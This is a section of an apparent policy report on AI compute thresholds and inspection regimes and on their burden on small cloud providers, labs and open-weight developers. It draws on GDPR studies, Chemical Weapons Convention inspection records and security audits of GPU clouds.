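The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a good test of how fixed regulatory costs affect small firms because it applied to large and small companies at once. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to European customers before and after the law. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% on average. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice as much, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

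Customers also moved towards bigger suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that websites used, for instance to place advertisements or measure traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

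*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit, and that the entry of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users and earned little, so their developers had less reason to stay than a company that owns $30 million of chips would.

These studies support the model's main prediction, that a fixed cost weighs more on small firms. They also show that an operator can close or sell up instead of complying, hiding or refusing, an outcome the model omits. The GDPR is a weaker guide to evasion, because all three studies measured business results and none measured compliance.

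As enacted, the GDPR exempted organisations with fewer than 250 staff from some record-keeping, but not if they handled personal data more than occasionally. Nearly every business does, so the exemption covered few small firms. An AI rule that exempted small providers unless they regularly hosted training jobs would fail in the same way.

### Where proposals draw the line

The staff cost matters only to operators that a rule covers, and the proposals differ enormously on who that is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest threshold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. At the other end, Heim and colleagues would involve only providers able to host very large jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*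 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, gives no fixed number. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the US bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, sets no size limit. The bill has not become law.

| Proposal | Line | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | clusters of 16 H100-equivalents | chips must sit in monitored facilities | no monitoring |
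| The same draft, for training runs | 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | approval and monitoring, then a ban | no approval |
| Scher and Thiergart | sites able to support a large training run | proof that the chips did no banned work | a report, with an inspection to confirm it |
| Heim and colleagues | providers able to host very large jobs | keep records, check customers, cut off violators | none of these duties |
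| Legisletter, on S. 2938 | models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | federal testing | none of these duties |
| Sanders and Casar | a model's abilities | ban on superintelligence | no exemption by size |

Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's threshold, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working jointly on a job. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed the threshold, at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

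The number is this low so that an unmonitored cluster could not finish a banned run at a useful speed. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 H100s would need 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A provider with 1,000 H100s could finish the 10<sup>24</sup> run in 29 days, and Princeton's 300 chips could finish it in 97.

This regime would burden a university or a small cloud much more than occasional visits would. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and operators could not keep a larger cluster anywhere else. Some owners would have to move their machines or give them up. The cost of compliance could then approach the value of the operator's whole business, so the $400,000 in the worked example would not apply. In that case, the model implies heavy evasion and resistance unless detection and penalties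 were very strong. Scher and his MIRI co-authors expect some resistance. They reject voluntary registration partly because "some actors will inevitably refuse to participate", and they would have police and intelligence agencies look for chips as well.

The limits on training would affect smaller labs and open-weight developers more than the limits on chips. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the threshold for the ban. The draft also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in three days. Many small developers adapt models that others have published, so this lower limit could affect more of them than the main one. Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer could use only methods on an approved list, and Princeton's cluster would reach that level in about a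 day. A university that complied could still lose much of the research it bought its cluster to do.

Other treaty proposals would take large training runs away from private developers. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Bilge's plan for a joint international laboratory that alone could develop models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10<sup>24</sup> for a multinational consortium. Under either plan, a small lab training models above the threshold would have to stop, even if it admitted inspectors.

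*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early treaty draft, took some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the lowest compute thresholds would put ordinary university and start-up work under controls closer to the convention's rules for nerve agents than to its routine inspections of commercial plants.

Heim and colleagues would set a much higher threshold, covering providers that can support large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At $3 an hour, a $10 million job would equal more than half of the 1,000-chip provider's yearly sales, so few providers of that size would host one. For this reason, Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition. They also say that unless other countries adopt the scheme, customers could move to places with weaker oversight.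 In the model's terms, B would turn negative for providers in those places.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres, because a violator of a ban on large training runs could spread one over several modest sites of, for example, 5,000 chips each. Small sites could earn an exemption, but only after the owner had reported its chips and inspectors had confirmed the report, so even exempt operators would bear some burden.

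One of their suggestions would suit some small providers far better than others. Inspectors could limit how much data flows in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions with a finished model, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code, which removes much of the worry about trade secrets. A company that sells answers from existing models might accept this gladly, but a neocloud that rents out chips for training would lose its product.

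American bills also differ widely in how they measure size. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a "covered data center" by a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If that means operations per second, the usual unit for capacity, the threshold is about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the MIRI figure. Every university and nearly every neocloud site would fall below that threshold.

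Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by its abilities, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could disempower humanity. No person or entity could develop or deploy it, and advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

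The lack of a size limit matters most to open-weight developers. A developer cannot control how others modify a model after release, and the phrase about easy modification could make it answerable for their changes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. On that reading, a small firm that runs a downloaded model might be covered. A small cloud provider would have a different difficulty, since it can measure a tenant's chip-hours but not what the tenant's model can do.

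### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A threshold set in training operations is easier to check, but it becomes less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can match the capability of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with only 10<sup>26</sup>/g<sup>t</sup> operations.

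Estimates of g vary. The MIRI draft uses a historical rate of threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. At the sixfold rate, matching the original run would take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. The next table gives the number of H100s that could do the matching run in 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
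|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |

Smaller operators start out of range but are well within it two or three years later. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a far higher rate for reproducing existing abilities. At sixtyfold, about 480 chips would be enough after one year. The post is weaker evidence than the published estimates, but the gap between them shows how much the prediction depends on a rate that nobody knows well.

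A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold each year, which brings in more small operators. In the earlier illustration, lowering it from 1,000 chips to 100 more than tripled the number of sites covered. Each cut adds operators that must spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance. If the regulator leaves the threshold unchanged, those operators stay exempt, and some of them can eventually train the kind of models the rule was meant to cover.

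The MIRI draft calculates that the cluster size requiring monitoring would also shrink threefold each year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. It warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and says it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. To prevent this, it would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training.

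Such research doesn't need much hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to the early stage of training in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow this progress dramatically, even if they held developers to eight H100s. An exempt university group could therefore help make the exemption obsolete. Barnett also found that the computing power needed for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling each year, which may shift more of this work to large companies.

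Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the problem already exists. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) wrote that the count includes the later stages of training and called the figure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute.

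Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models if used alone, and that Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This counts against reading the proposal as a way to burden competitors.

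If "large developers" were defined by company size as well as training compute, a small lab could be exempt even if it did a 10<sup>25</sup> training run. A mid-sized neocloud could rent out enough chips for such a run. The exemption would spare small labs the cost of compliance, but the risk may be growing among those labs.

The disclosure does not show that small operators can match the frontier now. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Nesov roughly estimated that matching one of those models would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even with the latest improvements. The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a small lab with enough chips may not know how to use them as well. According to another reply, secret projects are nonetheless easier than supporters of a monitored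 slowdown had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Regulators could instead set limits on a measure of the model itself. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Among smaller operators, such limits would shift compliance work from cloud providers to developers, because a provider can report chip-hours from its billing system but only the developer could report loss. An inspector would need access to the model to check the reported loss.

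### What the model leaves out

In the model, operators know the rule exists. Very small providers may have no compliance staff, and some would probably fail to declare because they didn't know they had to. Inspectors might think they were evading the rule on purpose. A simple form and a letter explaining it would get more of these firms to declare than a higher fine would.

The cost model also treats each operator as if it decided alone. If every provider pays for inspection, they can all pass the cost to customers by raising prices a little. A provider that expects its rivals to stay out of inspection cannot do that, so it has more reason to stay out too. A small operator's decision may therefore depend on whether the first few enforcement cases convince it that others will comply.

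The model also leaves out governments. A state that funds its own AI industry may enforce the rule gently against local companies, which lowers both p and F. It could also pay small operators' compliance costs, which the worked example suggests would be cheap. At $400,000 each, covering 100 providers would cost $40 million a year.

The model's most important omission is people's convictions. Some people would refuse inspection even if it were free, because they believe governments should not supervise what people compute or publish. Others would accept it at a loss because they think uninspected AI is dangerous. The model could include these convictions as an extra cost or benefit of complying, but nobody knows how to estimate their value in advance.

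Conviction probably matters least at a neocloud with bank loans and a few large customers, where both sides of the inequality are large. It matters most among open-weight developers who give their models away. A volunteer group has few customers to lose and little money to pay a fine, so both sides are small and its members' beliefs could easily decide the outcome. A subsidy would help distinguish operators that object to the cost, which should accept inspection once someone else pays for it, from those that object on principle, which would still refuse.

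## How small chemical firms fared under treaty inspection

When the United States was deciding in the 1990s whether to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, critics raised the same worry about fixed costs and predicted that inspection would hurt small chemical firms most. Almost thirty years of records now bear on that prediction, although few separate small firms from large ones.

### What Washington expected

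In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, estimated that at least 10,000 American plants made enough unscheduled organic chemicals to fall under the treaty. Large companies expected to manage the paperwork without many new staff. The Office thought small companies would find it harder, especially the custom manufacturers, about 230 firms that mostly had fewer than 100 employees and annual sales below $40 million. They made batches to order, so they often could not predict the next year's output and would have to keep amending their declarations.

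Many small firms had not heard of the treaty. In early 1993 the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and 110 came. The Office warned that small chemical companies might not even subscribe to the Federal Register, where the US government publishes new rules.

The company that hosted the first American trial inspection spent $10,000 on it, for 100 hours of staff time. The Defense Department estimated that an inspection would cost $200,000 to $500,000 at large, complex sites with highly proprietary or secret military work, though the Office thought this might be too high. The Office expected the great majority of companies to cooperate, but with so many sites involved, it thought a few would probably refuse to let inspectors in.

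In April 1997, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the treaty's effects on business (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted earlier testimony by the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld that big companies "get along fine with big government" because they have staff in Washington to deal with it. Rumsfeld argued that this ability is a barrier to entry for smaller companies that lack it. Helms, who opposed the treaty, said it would affect between 3,000 and 8,000 businesses, and that thousands of them did not know it.

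Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that about 2,000 companies would have any obligations and that 90% of those would only have to fill in a short form. He doubted that many "mom-and-pop businesses" made 200 tons of chemicals a year. The Commerce Department also expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, and it expected about 40 inspections a year.

The two sides also disagreed about who spoke for small firms. Helms pointed out that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the treaty's main supporter in industry, had only 191 members. These firms owned more than 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, so they were hardly typical. But the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*,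 a summary from the time of the debate. This counts against the idea that small firms opposed inspection as a group, though it is weaker evidence about firms that belonged to no association.

Large chemical companies helped bring smaller ones under the treaty. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had convinced the large companies that military work damaged their image. Their association backed a ban on chemical weapons from 1978, partly because its members no longer made them and partly to influence the text. In 1991 it joined foreign associations in urging negotiators to extend random inspections to every plant able to make weapons agents or their ingredients, which would spread the burden beyond the mostly Western makers of listed chemicals. Negotiators accepted much of the proposal, and the treaty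 came to cover thousands of ordinary plants, many of whose owners had not followed the talks.

US law requires agencies to analyse how new rules affect small businesses. In its *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) expected the treaty rules to affect some 2,000 firms but could not say how many were small. It believed most would be "substantial businesses", since only substantial producers would exceed the thresholds. Eighteen respondents sent about 400 comments on the draft rules, but none addressed the Bureau's initial small-business analysis.

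The Bureau narrowed the rules where the treaty left room. It exempted organic chemicals in food, and mixtures containing less than 30% of a Schedule 2 chemical. It also applied the Schedule 2 threshold to each plant's output separately. In one of its examples, a site has three plants that make 90, 30 and 10 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. The site makes 130 kilograms in total but declares nothing. An AI rule written this way would exempt a site with three clusters each just under the limit.

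### What inspections cost

Inspections of American companies began in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because Congress did not pass the necessary law until late 1998 and the Commerce Department issued its rules a year after that. That September, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that inspections had cost the first seven companies between $6,000 and $107,000 each (Brock 2000, *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*).

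Part of the range arose because companies counted different costs. One included briefing its executives afterwards, another included a practice inspection, and a third included the business it lost by halting production for safety. Brock's office could not audit the figures. All the sites inspected by then handled Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, which are subject to the strictest inspections, so Brock expected visits to ordinary plants to cost less.

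The companies believed they had kept their trade secrets. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storage room that inspectors would not enter, and another covered labels on pipes. Some wrote summaries of production data because the raw records would have revealed too much. None reported bad publicity. The evidence on publicity is stronger than the evidence on secrets, since a company would notice bad publicity but might never learn that an inspector had leaked a secret.

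Inspection costs then fell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first five years, put the average at about $24,000 over 67 inspections. That was 55% below the $54,172 that the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999) had estimated from only two mock inspections. By 2025 the reported average was $11,928 over 21 inspections, according to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a request to renew its reporting forms. Companies and officials had learned to prepare efficiently, but inspectors had also moved from Schedule 2 sites to plants with shorter visits.

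The 2025 request also gives an average of 577 hours of work per inspection, which is almost certainly too high because it comes from the mock inspections held before 2000. At the request's rate of $56.52 an hour, that much work would cost about $32,600, nearly three times what companies reported. The reported cost would pay for about 211 hours, or five weeks of one person's time.

| | US coverage | Inspections a year | Cost to the company |
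|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 forecast | at least 10,000 plants | no figure | $10,000 in one trial; up to $500,000 at military sites |
| 1997 and 1999 forecasts | about 2,000 sites or firms | 40 | $54,172 |
| Record to February 2006 | just over 640 sites | about 12 | about $24,000 |
| 2025 figures | 498 filings for unscheduled chemicals | 21 | $11,928 |

Declarations cost much less. The Commerce Department estimates that the form for an unscheduled plant takes 5.3 hours, or about $300 of staff time, although it tested this on only four companies. It later introduced a one-page form for plants with nothing new to report, which saves only 12 minutes because nearly all the work is collecting the records.

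None of these averages shows what a small firm paid. When asked how it reduces the burden on small businesses, the Commerce Department replied that "most U.S. chemical plants are large businesses" and that it requires the same minimum from everyone. Still, a visit costing $11,928 would take 0.03% of annual sales at a custom manufacturer with revenue of $40 million. Rumsfeld was probably right that small firms bear a higher cost relative to their size, but that cost has been slight for those above the thresholds.

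The Department invited public comments on the renewal in March 2025 and received none. This is some evidence that inspection was not painful, since companies that found it so had reason to comment. The evidence is weaker for small firms than for large companies with lawyers, because small firms that never read the Federal Register in 1993 may not read it now.

### Who declared, and how late

The American register turned out much smaller than forecast. The 1999 assessment estimated that 1,911 companies would declare unscheduled chemicals, while the 2025 request lists 498 filings in that class, including any amendments. Officials had exempted plastics, food and other products since 1993, which kept many plants off the register. The 1999 number was also a rough estimate from voluntary company surveys.

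Some of the difference could come from firms that never declared. In its 2006 review, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would soon gain wider power to check undeclared facilities, which suggests it did not assume its list was complete. It also described honest mistakes by head-office staff, who sometimes prepared declarations from sales figures when the rules required production figures. Companies then had to correct the declarations.

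Britain and India publish longer series. The British column shows the number of organisations by filing year, and the Indian column shows the number of sites by production year.

| Year | UK declarants, organic chemicals | UK inspections of such sites | Indian sites, organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 153 | 0 | no figure |
| 2007 | 125 | 6 | 360 |
| 2010 | 106 | 5 | 532 |
| 2016 | 91 | 7 | 535 |
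| 2023 | 71 | 4 | 602 |
| 2025 | 66 | 3 | no figure |

The number of British declarants rose from 132 in 1997 to a peak in 1998, probably because some firms missed the first deadline or learned of the duty late. It has since fallen by more than half. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not explain the fall, but the most likely reason is that the chemical industry shrank. Inspectors first visited an organic-chemical site in 2003, six years after the treaty took effect. Between 2016 and 2025 they made 40 such visits to a group that averaged 77 declarants, so a typical declarant could expect a visit about once every 19 years.

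Britain also collects data from organisations that handle Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in amounts too small for a full declaration. In 2025, 253 of them reported, and the yearly total has stayed between 253 and 291 since 2011. Several hundred small organisations can evidently report every year when an authority knows who they are and writes to them. The count leaves out any organisations the authority has not found.

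*Declarations*, a page from India's national authority, shows that the number of declared organic-chemical sites in India rose by 242 between 2007 and 2023, with 172 of them added in the first three years. The authority does not say how many of the 172 were new factories and how many were old ones it had only just found. Sites increased by about 1% a year after 2010. The same growth rate before 2010 would explain about 10 of the 172, while a rate of 8% a year would explain about 93. The remaining 79 to 162 sites would be old factories found late, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the whole rise. A change in how India counted sites could also have contributed.

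India passed its chemical weapons law in 2000. If this estimate is roughly right, the authority was still finding large numbers of plants seven to ten years later, even though they were fixed buildings that it could have looked up in factory records. The firms weren't necessarily hiding, since the American seminars suggest that many didn't know they had to file.

The OPCW (2022) counted more than 5,400 declared sites in 88 countries for 2020, and more than 4,200 industry inspections since 1997, or about 170 a year. At the slightly higher 2024 rate, visiting every inspectable site once would take about 25 years.

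International figures on late filing count governments, not firms. In *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), the OPCW reported that 21 of the 90 countries with something to declare for 2024 missed the deadline. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year. A government may be late because one company or its own office was slow.

Governments that were late to comply were a bigger problem earlier on. In 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, about 15% of member states had not submitted their first declaration, and only 35% had passed all the laws the treaty requires. The Bureau complained that this put compliant countries at a competitive disadvantage, since inspectors could choose only from declared plants. A firm in a country that had declared nothing could not be routinely inspected, even if it made no effort to hide.

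### Refusals, warrants and universities

Brock's testimony, the 2006 review and the 2025 request report no company turning inspectors away, though the Office of Technology Assessment had expected a few to do so. The 2006 review describes disagreements over access in the first eighteen months, but these were between American officials and the inspectors, over how much of a site the treaty opened to inspection. Better site tours and clearer definitions of a "plant" settled these disagreements. In Britain, all five inspections in 2025 ended without incident, and the inspectors praised the sites' cooperation.

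These reports come from agencies that want the system to appear to run smoothly, and a refusal in the United States might never become widely known. An owner there may withhold consent for any reason or none. The 1999 rules give the owner four hours to decide, after which the government goes to a judge, who normally hears only the government's side. For a routine inspection, the judge issues an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The government must show how the OPCW chose the site and that the choice was reasonable. Refusing therefore delays the inspection by perhaps a few days.

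Congress could have tried to authorise inspections without warrants. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in industries that the government already regulates closely. In 1981, for example, it let safety inspectors enter mines without a warrant. Legal scholars doubted that this exception covered chemicals, because the Court had said in a 1986 case involving Dow Chemical that chemical firms keep some right to privacy. Data centres have been regulated much more lightly than mines or chemical firms, so an American AI inspectorate would probably also need either consent or a warrant, and a neutral method of choosing sites that it could explain to a judge.

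Challenge inspections have a stricter legal requirement. If an owner refuses one, the U.S. Code requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which means evidence that a search will probably turn up a violation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) again allowed four hours to consent. Nobody has yet had to use this procedure. The warrant requirement could protect the owner of an undeclared AI cluster, because an unusual electricity bill might not persuade a judge. Even if an automatic trigger like the one AMC Insights proposes started an inspection under a treaty, inspectors could still be refused entry in the United States.

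American and British rules give universities no special status and regulate them by the quantity they make. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research does not have to declare that production under the treaty, and few university departments make 200 tonnes of any chemical. Britain also requires a licence to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, with limited exemptions to support medical research. It issued 11 such licences in 2025 for research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes. Most academic chemists are exempt because they work on a small scale. An AI rule would exempt university clusters in the same way only if its threshold were well above their size, and the 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is far below their size.

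### The treaty that drug companies opposed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In the late 1990s its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, many of them to drug companies. Congress requested Brock's testimony because of this protocol. Brock testified that the companies feared the loss of trade secrets, cost and harm to their reputation. Chemical companies had raised similar concerns before the chemical weapons treaty, and Brock found that few of them had so far come true under inspection.

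This did not reassure the drug industry. Its trade association had supported the chemical treaty but opposed the kind of visits proposed for the biological weapons treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The government said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and doubted that it would catch cheats. Industry opposition supported the government's position but was only one cause of the rejection, since the government also had its own reasons.

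The same industry took opposite positions on the chemical and germ weapons treaties, although the two had much the same moral purpose and germ weapons are at least as widely condemned as chemical ones. A large part of the difference came from what an inspection could reveal. A bulk chemical is rarely a secret, and a company can cover the pipes that show how it is made. But Brock noted that a sample of a drug company's product might be enough to give a competitor an advantage.

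Smaller labs that sell access to their models are closer to the drug companies, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the product. The neoclouds that host those models are in a similar position. Open-weight developers have less to lose from inspection because they have already published their weights, though their training data and methods may still be confidential.

### From chemical plants to AI chips

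Inspection visits should cost little for AI too. The earlier cost model assumed $100,000 for a data-centre visit, and chemical companies report costs of about an eighth of that. A chip count and a check of records need not take longer than a tour of a chemical plant. At one visit every 23 years, the cost would average about $520 a year.

AI inspection would also require monitoring between visits, and the chemical treaty offers little commercial experience of that. The treaty allows inspectors to install instruments at declared Schedule 1 sites, but the OPCW has never done so at a commercial plant in the United States. The chemical averages therefore do not show whether the cost model's assumption of $400,000 a year for compliance staff is realistic.

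Chemical plants are also easier for inspectors to find than AI chips. When chemical companies merge, the Bureau of Industry and Security receives an amended declaration with a new name, but the reactors stay at the same address. A neocloud can move its chips to another building, sell them abroad or lease them to someone else. India appears to have spent a decade finding its chemical factories, even though they could not move. A register of AI chips that took as long to fill would be out of date before it was complete, because many of the chips would have changed hands or gone out of use. This is a reason to start with chip makers' sales records rather than owners' declarations.

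Chemical companies had little reason to resist the ban itself. By the time their association endorsed it, its members had stopped making chemical weapons, and joining the campaign improved their reputation. The treaty restricted almost nothing they wanted to sell. An AI agreement that only counted chips would be similar, but a cap on training would forbid work that smaller labs and open-weight developers consider legitimate and in many cases already do. There is also no shared taboo against training large models. The chemical record is therefore a fair guide to how operators would respond to chip counts, but a poor guide to how they would respond to a training cap.

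American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join the treaty. Members must restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, and the United States exported about $60 billion of chemicals a year in the late 1990s, according to the Bureau of Export Administration. Staying out would have cost exporters far more than inspection did, so B in the cost model was large. Small firms that sold only at home gained less, but they were subject to the same national law once large exporters had helped get the treaty ratified. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive by allowing chip exports only to countries that admit inspectors.

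## Tests of how smaller suppliers behave

Most of the evidence on chemical inspections comes from the agencies that run them. Outsiders have also tested small suppliers by becoming their customers. The closest of these tests to AI inspection is a set of security audits of companies that rent out AI chips. Researchers have run larger tests of whom suppliers will serve in DNA synthesis and company formation, two other trades with many small firms.

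### Security audits of GPU clouds

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026, done for the third round of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's ranking of GPU clouds. The providers supplied the clusters, so they knew about the tests. The testers examined each cluster from a customer's position, using public descriptions of known faults.

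At some providers, one customer could see information about others. In the worst case, a chain of faults would have let one customer run programs on another's machines. The testers demonstrated this using two of their own accounts. The exposed customers included banks, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency. Most of the faults were simple. One provider's cluster software was more than two years out of date.

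Large companies also failed some checks. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has the second-highest ClusterMAX rating but ran an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum. One Bronze-rated provider, at the bottom of the ranking, did worse, failing all four checks in a comparison that Azure passed.

Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting security faults. The others offer at most a contact address for reports. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious reports, while Amazon and Oracle, in the testers' words, "have decided to cheap out".

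Every provider met the testers' 90-day deadline, either by confirming a repair in writing or by making one that the testers checked. One closed a serious leak within a week, while another needed reminders over several months for what was mainly a software upgrade. When a provider ignored the findings, delayed or argued, the testers told its customers, prospective customers and investors. By their account this worked every time, which supports the idea that customers and lenders could press neoclouds to accept inspection. They don't say how many providers needed such pressure.

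The result probably overstates how many providers would cooperate with an inspectorate, because all 25 had agreed to a test. Even if they had been a random sample and all had had faults to repair, finding no refusals among 25 would be compatible with up to about 11% of providers refusing (at the usual 95% confidence level), or more than 20 of the 209 providers SemiAnalysis tracked in 2025. Repairing a security fault also helps a provider win customers, whereas showing customer records to an inspector could drive customers away.

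Part of the pressure on providers came from publicity. One provider's marketing team twice asked the testers to remove or reword a published finding because it could damage the brand, and the testers refused. An inspection body that kept its findings confidential, as most companies would prefer, would have to rely on legal penalties instead of publicity.

Advance notice changed behaviour too. SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria in August 2025, before the previous round. It believes many then delayed handing over their clusters for weeks while they rushed to meet the criteria, and some repaired critical faults they had only just learned about. Inspectors who give notice would likewise see providers at their best, though the preparation itself would do some good.

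The improvement may not last. In 2025, SemiAnalysis showed that more than a dozen providers had left a known fault in Nvidia's software unrepaired. The 2026 testers found the same fault at several providers. Only a handful of the neoclouds in that round tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. A single visit can get a fault repaired, but a provider with too few engineers will soon fall behind on updates again.

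### Which providers lacked security certificates

A security certificate is some evidence that a company can pass an audit, because an outside auditor must examine its procedures. The two common ones are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, found a "long tail" of newer neoclouds with neither. Blocks and Files' article on that first ranking, *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, listed Massed Compute and Salad Cloud among the weakest providers, most of which lacked certificates.

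By November 2025, SemiAnalysis had made a certificate a minimum requirement. It rated 37 of the 84 providers it reviewed Bronze or better. Some of the rest failed for reasons other than lacking a certificate, such as having no modern chips. The table gives five of SemiAnalysis's findings.

| Provider | Business | Certificate in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corvex | serves US federal agencies, among others | SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several more |
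| Salad Cloud | marketplace for mostly consumer-grade chips | SOC 2, gained since March |
| Hydra Host | marketplace for other companies' machines | none, but an audit was pending |
| WhiteFiber | subsidiary of a former crypto miner, with contracts for 5,600 chips | none |
| Sharon AI | Australian provider expanding in the United States | no public evidence of one |

Salad Cloud obtained its certificate in less than eight months, so a small provider can close this gap when it has a reason to. The reason is often customer demand. Hydra Host had lost some business with very large companies because it had no certificate, and Corvex's government customers demand strict compliance. WhiteFiber was a publicly traded company with thousands of chips under contract, which suggests that size alone does not produce good paperwork.

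SemiAnalysis could not test every provider it wanted to. IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, did badly in a test in March 2025 and then told SemiAnalysis for more than three months that it had no capacity available. It may have been full, as several other providers were, or have wanted to avoid a second bad result. A lack of free capacity would not prevent an inspector from counting racks.

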